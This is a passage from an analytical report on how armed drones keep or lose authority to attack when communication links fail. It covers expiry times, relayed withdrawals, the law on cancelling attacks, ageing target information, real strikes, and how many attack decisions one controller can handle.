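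The figure of 61 seconds is correct if the two clocks differ by at most 1 second. If each clock could be wrong by a second in either direction, the controller would have to wait until his own clock showed 62. As Gray and Cheriton pointed out, only some clock errors are dangerous. A slow clock on the aircraft makes the authority last too long, and a fast clock at the station makes the controller reassign the target too early. The opposite errors only waste time. Any such calculation fails if a clock stops, like the one that Borghoff and colleagues froze in their test.

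If the renewal gives an end time, a delay in the message shortens A1's authority but cannot extend it. If it gives a duration that starts when the message arrives, a message that takes five seconds moves the end of A1's authority from second 61 to second 66. A1 can avoid this by starting its count when it requests the renewal. The request always comes before the controller's answer, so the delay can't push A1's deadline past the controller's.

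Authority can also expire when nobody meant to withdraw it. Suppose the station renews A1's authority every 10 seconds, for 60 seconds each time. If the link fails just before the renewal at second 10, A1's authority runs out at second 60, so an outage of just over 50 seconds can end it. If A1's clock is one second fast, its authority runs out at second 59, before the renewal at second 60 can arrive. An outage of just over 40 seconds can then be enough, because it blocks every renewal from second 10 through second 50.

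Other periods give similar results. The third column again includes a clock error of up to 1 second, while the last column assumes perfect clocks and no delay.

| Period of authority | Renewed every | Time A1 may still fire after its last renewal | Shortest outage that can end the authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 6 seconds | Just over 4 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 61 seconds | Just over 50 seconds |
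| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes and 1 second | Just over 9 minutes |

A longer authorization period lets the aircraft stay authorized through longer jamming, but it also leaves more time for an attack that the controller has tried to stop. Renewing the authorization more often helps slightly against jamming. With a 60-second period and a renewal every second, the authorization lasts through any outage shorter than 59 seconds, but no renewal schedule can extend it beyond 60 seconds after the last renewal received.

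Gray and Cheriton found that leases of about ten seconds gave most of the benefit of much longer ones in the file system they studied. That figure doesn't apply to weapons, because they were weighing network traffic against waiting time and a commander has to weigh missed targets against wrongful deaths. The right period for T1 depends on how quickly the facts there could change, and no public source appears to propose a figure.

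If the station's software sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the station is working, and the controller may have left his chair. But if he has to press a button every 10 seconds for each of three targets, he will have time for little else. One compromise is to let the software renew the 60-second authority but let only the controller extend the overall limit, such as 10:20. A renewal that arrives after A1's authority has expired should not restore it. By then A1 has been out of contact for about a minute, so the controller should look at the target again before he gives a new permission.

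### What a divided network cannot do

A proof from computing suggests that better software cannot remove the need for this choice. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch considered a service whose data sits on several computers, connected by a network that can lose messages. They proved that no such service can guarantee both availability, meaning that every request receives an answer, and consistency, meaning that every answer reflects the latest completed change.

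Gilbert and Lynch wrote about web services, so applying their argument to weapons is an inference. Suppose that the link between the controller and A1 is cut. In one case he withdraws authorization to attack T1 at second 10, and in another he doesn't. A1 receives nothing either way. If its software checks at second 30 whether it may still attack T1, it has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. A faster processor or stronger encryption would not help, because the information that A1 needs still could not reach it.

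The proof does not determine which of the two guarantees to give up. Banks often choose availability. A cash machine that has lost contact with its bank may still pay out a small sum, because the bank can recover an overdraft later. Nobody can undo a strike on people who have surrendered, so the case for giving up availability and holding fire is much stronger for an armed aircraft. An expiry time is a compromise that lets A1 act on an outdated permission for up to 61 seconds, after which it may not attack at all.

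The same limit applies when the group itself splits. Suppose that A1 and A2 can communicate with each other but not with A3 and A4. A common solution in computing is to let only the side with a majority continue, but this split is even, so neither side may reassign a target. Counting the controller's station as a fifth member guarantees a majority after any split into two. But if three aircraft are cut off from the fourth and the controller, they can agree on which of them holds T1 but can't determine whether the controller has withdrawn it.

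### Limits that work offline

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design that ties each AI system to the person or organization legally responsible for it. Before launch, a military system would receive limits on its area, period and classes of target, and its authority would expire at those limits even if it had no connection. The paper leaves the application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

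The example is a fictional drone that searches for people in the mountains. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can check. Each rule specifies a condition, what the drone may or may not do, and whom it must notify. An officer then approves the plan, and the system records that officer as the person who set its scope.

Before launch, the drone receives four of these rules, called edge clauses, on a dedicated chip. The chip checks each maneuver and blocks any that would break these rules, with or without a link. Two further rules, called cloud clauses, stay on a central system, which applies them to the drone's records after the drone reconnects. A revocation stops the drone from acting under the plan, but it can't reach the drone until the link returns. Until then, only the plan's own limits can end the drone's authority.

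Like A1 after second 10, the drone out of contact is therefore still bound by its limits but cannot receive a withdrawal. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that, for electronic credentials in general, the validity period limits how long someone can rely on a credential after it has been revoked. They do not suggest how long a mission's authority should last.

An armed version would have to keep every limit on attacks on the aircraft itself, in a form that the aircraft can check alone, such as "one release at T1, by A1 only". Checking a cloud clause after the flight may be acceptable when a rescue drone has strayed from its route. But if a quota for the whole group were a cloud clause, an aircraft that had lost its link would not be checked against it until after the attack.

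The system can require approval from both a commander and a legal officer for some kinds of engagement. If those approvals have to arrive over the link just before the attack, a silent aircraft can't carry out that kind of engagement. A force could combine two of the rules for silent aircraft by requiring these approvals for targets near civilians and relying on expiry for the rest.

Limiting the order to a class of target gives weaker protection, because an order that names "enemy tanks" instead of a specific target, T1, lets the aircraft choose which tank to attack after the link is lost. None of this has been properly tested yet. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question and plan simulations to measure how much their safeguards reduce harm.

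### Messages relayed by another aircraft

A link is often only partly lost. A1 may be behind a ridge and unable to receive the controller's signal, while A4 is high enough to communicate with both. No public military rule appears to settle whether A4 may relay an approval or a withdrawal to A1. The 2012 sentence addressed who had selected the target but not how that selection reached the weapon.

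Relaying an order differs from delegating authority, so A4 can pass the controller's order to A1 without having any authority of its own over T1. If the controller signs the order, A1 can check that A4 hasn't altered it.

A withdrawal should travel by every available route, because it can save the controller most of the wait for expiry. For example, if he withdraws T1 at second 10 and A4 delivers the message to A1 at second 14, A1's signed confirmation might reach him at second 18. He can then pass T1 to A2 about 43 seconds earlier than otherwise, if the confirmation also includes whether A1 has fired.

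The confirmation has to come from A1, because A4 can report only that it sent the message, not that A1 received it. If A1's confirmation is lost on the way back, A1 has already given up its authority, but the controller doesn't know this and has to wait until second 61. He may lose the target while he waits, but the delay cannot lead to two attacks.

Relaying an approval calls for more caution. The order should name A1 and give an end time based on when the controller made his decision, so that a delay in the relay doesn't extend the approval. The relay may be able to carry a short order but not video, and the controller might then approve an attack with no current view of T1. If A4 can see the target, its picture may be enough. Otherwise he should not approve or renew the attack, even though the order would get through.

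An aircraft might also need to stop an attack without an order from the controller. Suppose A1 has permission to attack T2 but has lost contact with the controller, and A4 detects people surrendering there. A4 cannot revoke the controller's authorization, but it can report the surrender to A1, and A1 can hold fire. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar one-way rule for software that learns from a person's past decisions. The software may narrow an AI system's authority or refer a case to a person, but it may never widen that authority. They also limit how far it may narrow that authority, because a wrongful refusal can do harm too. In a group of aircraft, an enemy who could send false reports of surrender could protect every target, so these messages need signatures as well.

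### What the public record shows

Public information about armed drones deals mostly with where the aircraft goes after it loses contact. A Reaper's crew loads a route in advance, and if the link drops, the aircraft follows that route while the crew tries to reconnect. This procedure doesn't always work. In September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and flew toward the country's northern border, and the US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down.

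A Reaper's crew sends the command to fire over the control link. If the link fails before they send it, the aircraft doesn't fire, so Reapers need no rule about whether an earlier permission still holds. Such a rule becomes necessary when an aircraft can time its own weapon release, as newer ones are meant to do. No public account of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets appears to explain what happens to a permission when the link is lost.

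The most relevant American trials came from Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It developed software to let one person supervise a group of uncrewed aircraft where an enemy jams communications. In November 2018, DARPA announced the results of three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander gave the group its objectives. The aircraft then searched for and engaged targets protected by simulated air defenses, without communications or satellite navigation. The aircraft were stand-ins for strike aircraft, and the engagements were not live attacks.

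DARPA reported in 2019 that, in a further series of tests, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives without live human direction when communications degraded or failed. This resembles the second rule for silent aircraft, except that the aircraft follow a broad mission plan instead of a list of approved targets.

CODE's aircraft engaged both targets planned in advance and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission. The 2012 directive was in force at the time. Its sentence on lost communications allowed a semi-autonomous weapon that had lost contact to attack a planned target that an operator had selected, but probably not one that appeared after contact failed. The tests did not break the directive, which allowed research on autonomous weapons, but a fielded aircraft that did the same would probably have needed senior review. It is unclear from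 the public accounts what the mission commander had authorized for the pop-up targets, or whether he could have withdrawn an objective after the aircraft lost contact. The accounts show that a group can continue its mission without a link, but not that it still has valid authority to attack.

In a test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force program for bombs that communicate with one another after release, two bombs flew to a default impact point chosen in advance. An F-16 dropped them on December 15, 2020. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the program, the bombs made contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer, and determined from preset rules that it was not the highest-priority target. They then identified the two targets with the highest priority. Because the wrong software had been loaded, the new guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and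 both flew to the fail-safe point instead.

The failure occurred inside the bombs and had nothing to do with a lost link, but the designers had faced a similar question about what a weapon should do when the information it needs does not arrive. A released bomb cannot fly home, so they chose beforehand where it would land. An uncrewed aircraft that has not yet released its weapons has the easier option of keeping them. If a force does use a fail-safe impact point, somebody has to check that it is empty before the release, and the point becomes less safe as time passes after that check.

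## What happens when the target's status changes?

A target, like a fail-safe impact point, can change after someone has checked it. Soldiers can surrender, a truck can drive off or a family can walk past, while the permission stored in the aircraft stays the same. Even when every link works, somebody has to notice the change and act on it before the weapon arrives.

### The duty to call off an attack

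Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I calls for cancelling or suspending an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate. Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They keep this protection only while they avoid hostile acts and do not try to escape.

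Articles 41 and 57(2)(b) set different standards of awareness. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances *should* recognize, as out of the fight. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, read "becomes apparent" in Article 57(2)(b) more narrowly, as covering only an attacker who becomes fully aware that the attack is unlawful. Carelessness falls under the separate duty to verify the target. On that reading, a controller who never looks at a screen showing people with their hands raised has not breached Article 57(2)(b), but may well have breached Article 41.

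The treaty does not name the person who must cancel an attack. Britain declared that the duty falls only on those with "the authority and the practical possibility" to do it, and Switzerland confined it to commanders of battalions and larger units in a reservation it later withdrew. Sassòli and Quintin reject any limit based on rank and argue that anyone who knows that an attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so. An analyst watching A3's video who has a hold-fire button must press it if he sees children beside T1, even if he has no authority to permit an attack.

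Software complicates this because the law imposes duties on people. If A3 detects the children and nobody opens its report, arguably nothing has become apparent to anyone. That would be a weak justification for designing a system in which such reports go unread. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation, and the people who chose and configured the system had that duty too.

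According to Sassòli and Quintin, the Protocol bound 173 states by 2014, and the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran were among those that had not joined. Sassòli and Quintin consider the duty to call off an unlawful attack part of customary law, which binds those states as well. American practice supports this view. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet used the exact wording of Article 57(2)(b) before states had adopted the Protocol. After American aircraft bombed a hospital during the 1983 invasion of Grenada, the United States replied that the pilots could not have identified it as a hospital, which implies that they should have stopped if they had identified it.

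In 2023 the Department of Defense added to its *Law of War Manual* a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The revised manual also describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption helps a controller who is in doubt, but not one who is confidently relying on old information. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* addresses the second case more directly, stating that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and have to take account of changes on the ground.

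### Five ways a target can change

Some changes in a target's status end the permission to attack under that permission's own terms. After other changes, the aircraft can pass all of its own checks and still carry out an unlawful attack.

| Change | Does the permission end by its own terms? | What a person has to decide | Would a strike still be lawful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The soldiers surrender or are disabled | Only if the order makes this a condition | Whether the surrender is clear, and whether the vehicle is still worth attacking | Not against those soldiers |
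| The target proves to be something else | No | Whether the identification was wrong | Not if it is civilian |
| Civilians come near | Only if the order sets a distance that the aircraft can check | Whether the expected harm is now excessive | Depends on the harm and the advantage |
| Another aircraft has already destroyed it | Only if the order allows one strike in total and the aircraft knows about it | Whether anything worth attacking remains | Probably not |
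| It leaves the approved area | Yes | Whether to give a new permission | Perhaps, but nobody has authorized it |

When soldiers surrender, they may be protected even if their truck is not. If they walk well away from it, the truck can remain a military objective. If they stand beside it with their hands up, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives little guidance, because its test of excessive harm covers only harm to civilians, and surrendering soldiers are not civilians. The sound course is to hold fire until they are clear of the truck.

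When T2 turns out to be a bus, the permission to attack it was mistaken from the start, because the vehicle was always a bus. A change in how a target is used also removes the basis for an attack, as when a mortar crew leaves the farmhouse it was firing from.

Civilians near the target present the hardest decision, because the target itself is still lawful. Article 51 forbids using civilians as shields, but it also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. A controller therefore has to weigh the civilians' lives even if the enemy put them there.

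The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 defined an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 version covers only force used *against* such people or objects. On the group's reading, a system that hits T1 as planned and kills passers-by has not caused an unintended engagement under the new definition. A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the department had wanted to broaden the definition, not narrow it. Even so, testers who count only hits on the wrong target would overlook an aircraft that keeps hitting its intended target at the wrong moment.

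A second strike on a wreck wastes a weapon and may kill the wounded, whom Article 41 protects, and anyone who has come to help them. The "one weapon" limit in A2's order does not prevent this, because A2's count stays at zero when A4 destroys the truck. Damage is hard to judge from the air. A truck may burn without losing its cargo, so A4's report of a hit should suspend A2's permission until the controller has looked at the truck.

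An aircraft can respond on its own when a target leaves the approved area, since it only has to compare the target's position with a boundary. The order should also cover what happens if the truck comes back. If the truck leaves the permitted road, spends five minutes in the village and returns to the road before 10:20, it may now be carrying villagers. A2 should treat its permission as having ended when the truck left, and ask for a new one.

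### From A3's camera to A1's weapon

Suppose A1 has permission to attack T1, and people walk toward T1 where only A3 can see them. All the links work. The times below are invented, but the order of events would be much the same in any system that leaves the decision to the controller.

| Second | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | People come into A3's view near T1 |
| 4 | A3's software detects them and sends a report |
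| 6 | The report reaches the controller's display while he is examining T2 |
| 18 | He opens it |
| 26 | He judges that the strike would now be unlawful and withdraws T1 |
| 28 | A1 receives the withdrawal |
| 29 | A1's confirmation reaches him |

For 24 seconds after A3 detects the people, A1 may still fire at T1. Transmission takes only four of those seconds, so faster radios would barely help. The report waits unopened for another 12 seconds, depending mostly on how many other decisions the controller has to make, and he then takes eight seconds to decide. If A3 also sent its report straight to A1, and A1 held fire on receiving it, the danger of a new release would end at second 6.

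The argument for this automatic suspension is that A1 can resume a suspended attack but cannot undo a completed one. Holding fire is also less risky with an uncrewed aircraft, because no pilot is in danger while it circles and waits. Sassòli and Quintin count the ability to stay over a target for hours as one of a drone's legal advantages, because it gives the person deciding time to check. Holding fire when in doubt also has precedent in air forces. At the start of the Second World War, and again in Vietnam, aircrews had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify the target.

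A3 would only report that people were near T1, and A1 would only wait. The controller would still decide whether the attack should go ahead, as the law requires, so the software would not have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

False alarms are the most practical objection. Suppose that people approach in 50 of 1,000 planned attacks, that A3 detects them nine times out of ten, and that it raises a false alarm in one out of ten of the other attacks. A1 would then hold fire 140 times, 45 of them correctly and 95 because A3 had mistaken shadows, livestock or soldiers for such people, so about two-thirds of the suspensions would be mistakes. If three aircraft watched T1, each with the same independent error rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 27 percent of the attacks that nobody had approached, but together they would miss fewer of the people who did approach.

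A controller who sees mostly false alarms may start to clear them without looking. He may also trust A3 to catch civilians and stop watching for them himself. Sassòli and Quintin doubt how well anyone can write down the signs that convince a person to break off an attack, so A3 would have gaps that its designers may not know about.

The enemy could also exploit the rule. Even if A3 signs its reports, a row of mannequins might be enough to protect T1. The law permits much of this, as United Nations treaty texts list decoys and misinformation among lawful ruses of war. The Protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying his trust in legal protection, for example with a false surrender. Feigning surrender only to save a truck seems to fall outside that wording, although misusing a white flag breaks a separate rule. Sassòli and Quintin also ask whether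 anyone can invite the confidence of a machine at all, which no court has settled.

These objections count heavily against letting A3 *revoke* A1's permission, since a mannequin would then be enough to make the controller lose his target. They count much less against a suspension, which only delays him while he looks at T1 and decides. Automatic suspension is therefore the better default, provided that only the controller can lift it. If it lapsed after 30 seconds, A1 would regain its authority even if nobody had looked at T1. A1's own clear view of T1 should not lift it either, because A3 may see people whom a wall hides from A1.

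An exception seems justified if T1 is a mortar that is firing on friendly troops, because any delay may get some of them killed and the controller may already have accepted some risk to people nearby. He could specify in the order that A3's reports of civilians come to him without suspending the attack. Reports of surrender should still suspend it, because a crew that has really surrendered has stopped firing.

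### How approvals age

The controller can act on A3's report. But a target's status often changes without any aircraft seeing it, and the risk that this has happened grows with the time since an aircraft last saw the target clearly.

In a simple model, a target's status changes at random, on average once every 10 minutes. The chance that it has changed at least once since the picture was taken is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the age of the picture and T is the average time between changes. For a picture 90 seconds old, t/T is 0.15 and the chance is about 14 percent. For three independent targets, the exponent triples to −0.45, and the chance that at least one has changed is about 36 percent. These figures are illustrative, because no public source appears to have measured how often real targets change status.

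| Age of the picture | One target has changed | At least one of three has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 2% | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 14% |
| 90 seconds | 14% | 36% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 78% |
| 20 minutes | 86% | More than 99% |

What matters is how old the picture of the target is at impact, not at approval. A controller may consider a 30-second-old picture fresh when approving a strike, but if A1 then needs 45 seconds to reach its firing position and the weapon flies for 15, the picture is 90 seconds old when the weapon lands. A permission that runs from 10:00 to 10:20 may still be valid at 10:19 but rest on a picture that is almost certainly out of date. Renewing it does not help unless someone looks at the target again.

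Under the same model, the controller would need a picture no more than six seconds old for one target, or two seconds old for all three, to keep the chance of an unseen change at 1 percent. He would struggle to meet that limit by checking the targets himself, but A1 could keep its camera on T1 until release and hold fire if the view changed.

Real targets break both of the model's assumptions. Changes come at an uneven rate, since a road beside a school is quiet for hours and then full of children. Targets are also not always independent. If T1, T2 and T3 are trucks in one convoy, their crews may well surrender together. The chance that at least one has changed then falls toward 14 percent, but the chance that all three have rises from about 0.3 percent toward the same 14 percent. Not every change makes a strike unlawful, because a truck that has moved 50 meters along an empty road is still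 the same truck.

### The last abort point

A withdrawal is useful only if it arrives before the last abort point, which depends on the weapon. In the example above, suppose A1 fires at second 20 and the weapon takes 15 seconds to reach T1. A1 receives the withdrawal at second 28, seven seconds before impact. If the weapon accepts no orders after release, the last abort point was second 20 and the withdrawal is too late. If the weapon can be ordered to turn away until five seconds before impact, the last abort point is second 30, so the withdrawal arrives two seconds before it and the people near T1 survive.

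The controller's deadline is two seconds earlier still, because his order takes that long to arrive. His display should count down to second 28, not to second 30 or to impact.

A longer flight leaves more time for the target's status to change. Sassòli and Quintin cite a flight time of about 100 minutes for some classes of the Tomahawk cruise missile, and they conclude that the duty to cancel depends on whether a missile's design allows anyone to abort or divert it. The US Navy describes its Block IV Tomahawk as able to take a new target in flight over a two-way satellite link, and the American company AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature on its small Switchblade munitions that lets an operator break off an attack. With a laser-guided weapon, whoever holds the laser on the target can sometimes divert it by moving the spot to empty ground. Public descriptions like these show that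 such commands exist, but they rarely specify how late the commands work or how often they fail.

Under the "practical possibility" test, nobody breaches the duty to cancel an attack if the weapon cannot be recalled after release, so an army that bought only such weapons would have less legal responsibility from that point on. Another part of Article 57 closes most of this gap by requiring feasible precautions in the *choice* of weapons. A controller who also has recallable weapons available has a strong legal reason to use one against a truck beside an occupied house, but much less reason to use one against a radar in an empty field.

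### Strikes on old information

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He reported that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but said a viewer could easily have missed the child in real time. His findings fit a narrow reading of "becomes apparent", under which evidence on the screen does not count until someone recognizes it. They also support using software that can point out a child in the video, whatever its rate of false alarms.

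The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, appears to have relied on a much older picture. Two Tomahawks hit the building on the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

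The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed a fence between the two by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 they also showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the warning never reached the people who prepared the strike. The equivalent in the invented case would be A3's report reaching a station with no connection to A1 or its controller.

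One report said the imagery was about seven years old, but *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's account that much of the data was more than ten years old. The older figure fits better, because an image from 2019 should have shown the fence. CNN's sources also said that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets before those of fixed sites. That order accounts for how quickly a target changes but not for the age of its record, which matters just as much. If a building changes its use on average once in 20 years, a ten-year-old picture of it has a 39 percent chance of being wrong, the same as a five-minute-old picture of a truck whose status changes on average every ten minutes.

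A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon had published no findings by July, and later accounts of its internal review, such as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, rely on unnamed officials. Those officials blamed a combination of old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and too much faith that Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting platform, would catch outdated records. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

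No public evidence suggests that anyone recognized the school while the missiles were in flight. If no one did, the failure was in verifying the target before launch, and the ability to divert the missiles would not have helped.

The targeting platform showed planners alerts that old records needed a new check, but commanders set them aside to move quickly, according to CNN's sources. Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, and experts quoted by NDTV suggest automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps. Such checks would probably have identified the school. But if they only produce another alert, a commander in a hurry can dismiss it like the earlier ones. A suspension would block an attack on the target until somebody had looked at a recent image.

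## How many aircraft can one person validly authorize?

In the invented case, the same controller always has to look at that recent image, and he also gives the permissions, renews them and lifts the suspensions. Whether he can do this for four aircraft or for forty depends on whether he is supervising them or authorizing attacks. To supervise an aircraft, he needs to know roughly where it is and whether it is working, and to step in when it isn't. To authorize an attack, he has to judge a particular target, the people near it and what the strike would achieve. Four aircraft require no attack decisions if they find nothing all morning, but one aircraft over a busy road may find more targets than anyone could judge.

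### A queue for one controller

Suppose a controller takes 20 seconds on average to judge a request for permission to attack, and each aircraft sends one request every two minutes on average. With four aircraft, he receives two requests a minute and can judge three, so he is busy 67 percent of the time. Because the requests come at irregular times, many arrive while he is still judging another. The textbook formula for such a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision as S/(1 − ρ), where S is the average judgment time and ρ is the share of the time he is busy. For four aircraft this is 20/(1 − 0.667), or 60 seconds, of which the request spends 40 waiting.

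| Aircraft | Controller busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Requests that take over two minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 24 seconds | Under 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 30 seconds | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 4 | 67% | 60 seconds | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 120 seconds | 37% |
| 6 | 100% | No stable average | Rises toward 100% |

The fifth aircraft increases requests by a quarter and doubles the average time. With six, requests arrive on average as fast as the operator can judge them. The operator cannot use idle time to work ahead on requests that have not arrived, so the queue grows without limit.

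The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that judgment times vary widely, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that the controller does nothing but judge requests, one at a time and in order of arrival. Finally, it assumes that requests never expire and that an aircraft keeps sending new ones while its earlier ones wait.

Some of these assumptions overstate the delay. If every judgment took exactly 20 seconds, the average time from request to answer would fall to 40 seconds with four aircraft and 70 with five. If each aircraft sent its next request an average of two minutes after receiving an answer, six aircraft would keep the controller busy about 74 percent of the time, and the average time to an answer would be 43 seconds. Other assumptions understate the delay. Targets often appear together, and if three requests arrive at once, the last takes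 about a minute to answer even when no other requests are waiting. A real controller also has to read reports and renew permissions.

The result depends most on the 20 seconds the controller takes to review each request. If he needs 30, four aircraft take up all his time. If he spends only 10, the average time from request to decision with four aircraft drops from 60 seconds to 15. A controller under pressure can therefore clear the queue by reviewing requests less carefully, and every measure of his speed will improve.

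No public source appears to establish how long a sound judgment takes. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's law blog at West Point, relays accounts that operators in the Gaza war spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, an Israeli AI system. They reportedly often did little more than approve its recommendations, which had a reported error rate of 10 percent. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts. If they are accurate, 20 seconds can be far too short, and the table overstates what one person can do.

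### Experiments on missiles and aircraft

For decades, researchers have studied one person controlling many vehicles, mostly to find out whether that person can keep them all usefully employed. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an experiment closer to weapons decisions, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness fell significantly. The participants chose which missile to send where, but were not asked whether a target was lawful.

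*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites that study and others for the rule of thumb that performance gets significantly worse once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the queue above, the operator is busy just under 70 percent of the time with four aircraft and well over 70 percent with five.

Cummings and Mitchell criticized an older formula for the number of robots one person can control. It divides the time a robot can safely go without attention by the time each interaction takes, then adds one. If an aircraft can go 100 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the formula gives six. Cummings and Mitchell objected that this assumes the person attends to every aircraft immediately. They added waiting time to the interaction time, so if each aircraft also waits 20 seconds, the result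 falls to 100/40 + 1, or 3.5.

To measure the waiting, they ran an experiment in which one person supervised four simulated armed aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. Nine had some piloting experience, and none had operated uncrewed aircraft for real. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. There were four versions of the software, with three participants on each:

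- a text table of the schedule;
- the same information as a visual timeline;
- a timeline with warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The longest waits came from problems that nobody had noticed.

| Why an aircraft waited | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
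| The participant was working on its problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The participant was busy with another aircraft | 35.0 seconds |
| The participant had not realized that it needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

Including this waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions. The drop was smallest with the software that fired by itself, so even heavy automation did not remove the problem. A simple queue leaves out the third kind of waiting, because in it the controller sees every request as soon as he is free. The ranking is believable, but the exact figures mean little for a real mission, because only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than real time.

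NATO's HFM-170 research group gathered national demonstrations of one person supervising several uncrewed vehicles. The demonstrations concerned interfaces and supervision, and their vehicles and tasks differed too much to establish a limit on how many attack decisions one person can handle.

### Withdrawn targets that people attacked anyway

The same experiment also counted weapons released at the wrong targets, which bears more directly on authorization. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, some targets came off the approved list partway through a session, and a chat message announced the change. A participant who missed the message could still destroy the target. Participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones.

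Each busy session nominally offered three chances for this error and each quiet session two, so the rates were about seven in 36 and one in 24. The true number of chances varied because some aircraft never reached the withdrawn target. In this simulation, the link worked and the withdrawal appeared on the screen, but a good number of the attacks still went ahead. Signatures and confirmations do not help with this error, because the failure came after the message was displayed.

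The people whose software fired by itself had less to do and scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Yet they destroyed more withdrawn targets than the group with an ordinary timeline or the group with warnings and advice. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that this was automation bias, with participants letting the computer handle the weapons and not checking its actions against the updated list. Cummings had described the same tendency in other time-critical military tasks in 2004. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The group with only a text table also made more of these errors, so overload may well cause them even without automation.

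### One person and a hundred robots

A much larger trial, the final exercise of DARPA's OFFSET program on robot swarms, took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer their title question with a plain yes. Two trained commanders from the team that built the system took turns directing a mix of real and simulated ground and air vehicles through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days, they had 81 to 93 real vehicles available.

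Software estimated each commander's workload every five seconds, partly from sensors worn on the body. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 percent, as overload. IEEE Spectrum's summary, that commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time, is accurate but omits how unevenly the overload was distributed. On the day important visitors came to watch, 70 overload readings fell within the first 35 minutes, which amounts to about a sixth of that time. One spell lasted at least two minutes, long enough for the four aircraft in the queue to send four requests to attack.

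The estimate is also uncertain because Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a different task. When asked afterward what had contributed to their workload, one of the two commanders attributed the largest share, 35 percent, to vision. The true overload could therefore be higher or lower than estimated.

More importantly for authorization, the commanders hardly had to identify anything. Printed tags around the site stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the vehicles read each tag's number and looked up its meaning. The commander gave orders such as "survey this building", and software could pick the vehicles. There was never any question of whether a tagged enemy was really an enemy. The exercise is good evidence that one person can supervise about a hundred robots, but it shows almost nothing about how many attacks that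 person could judge.

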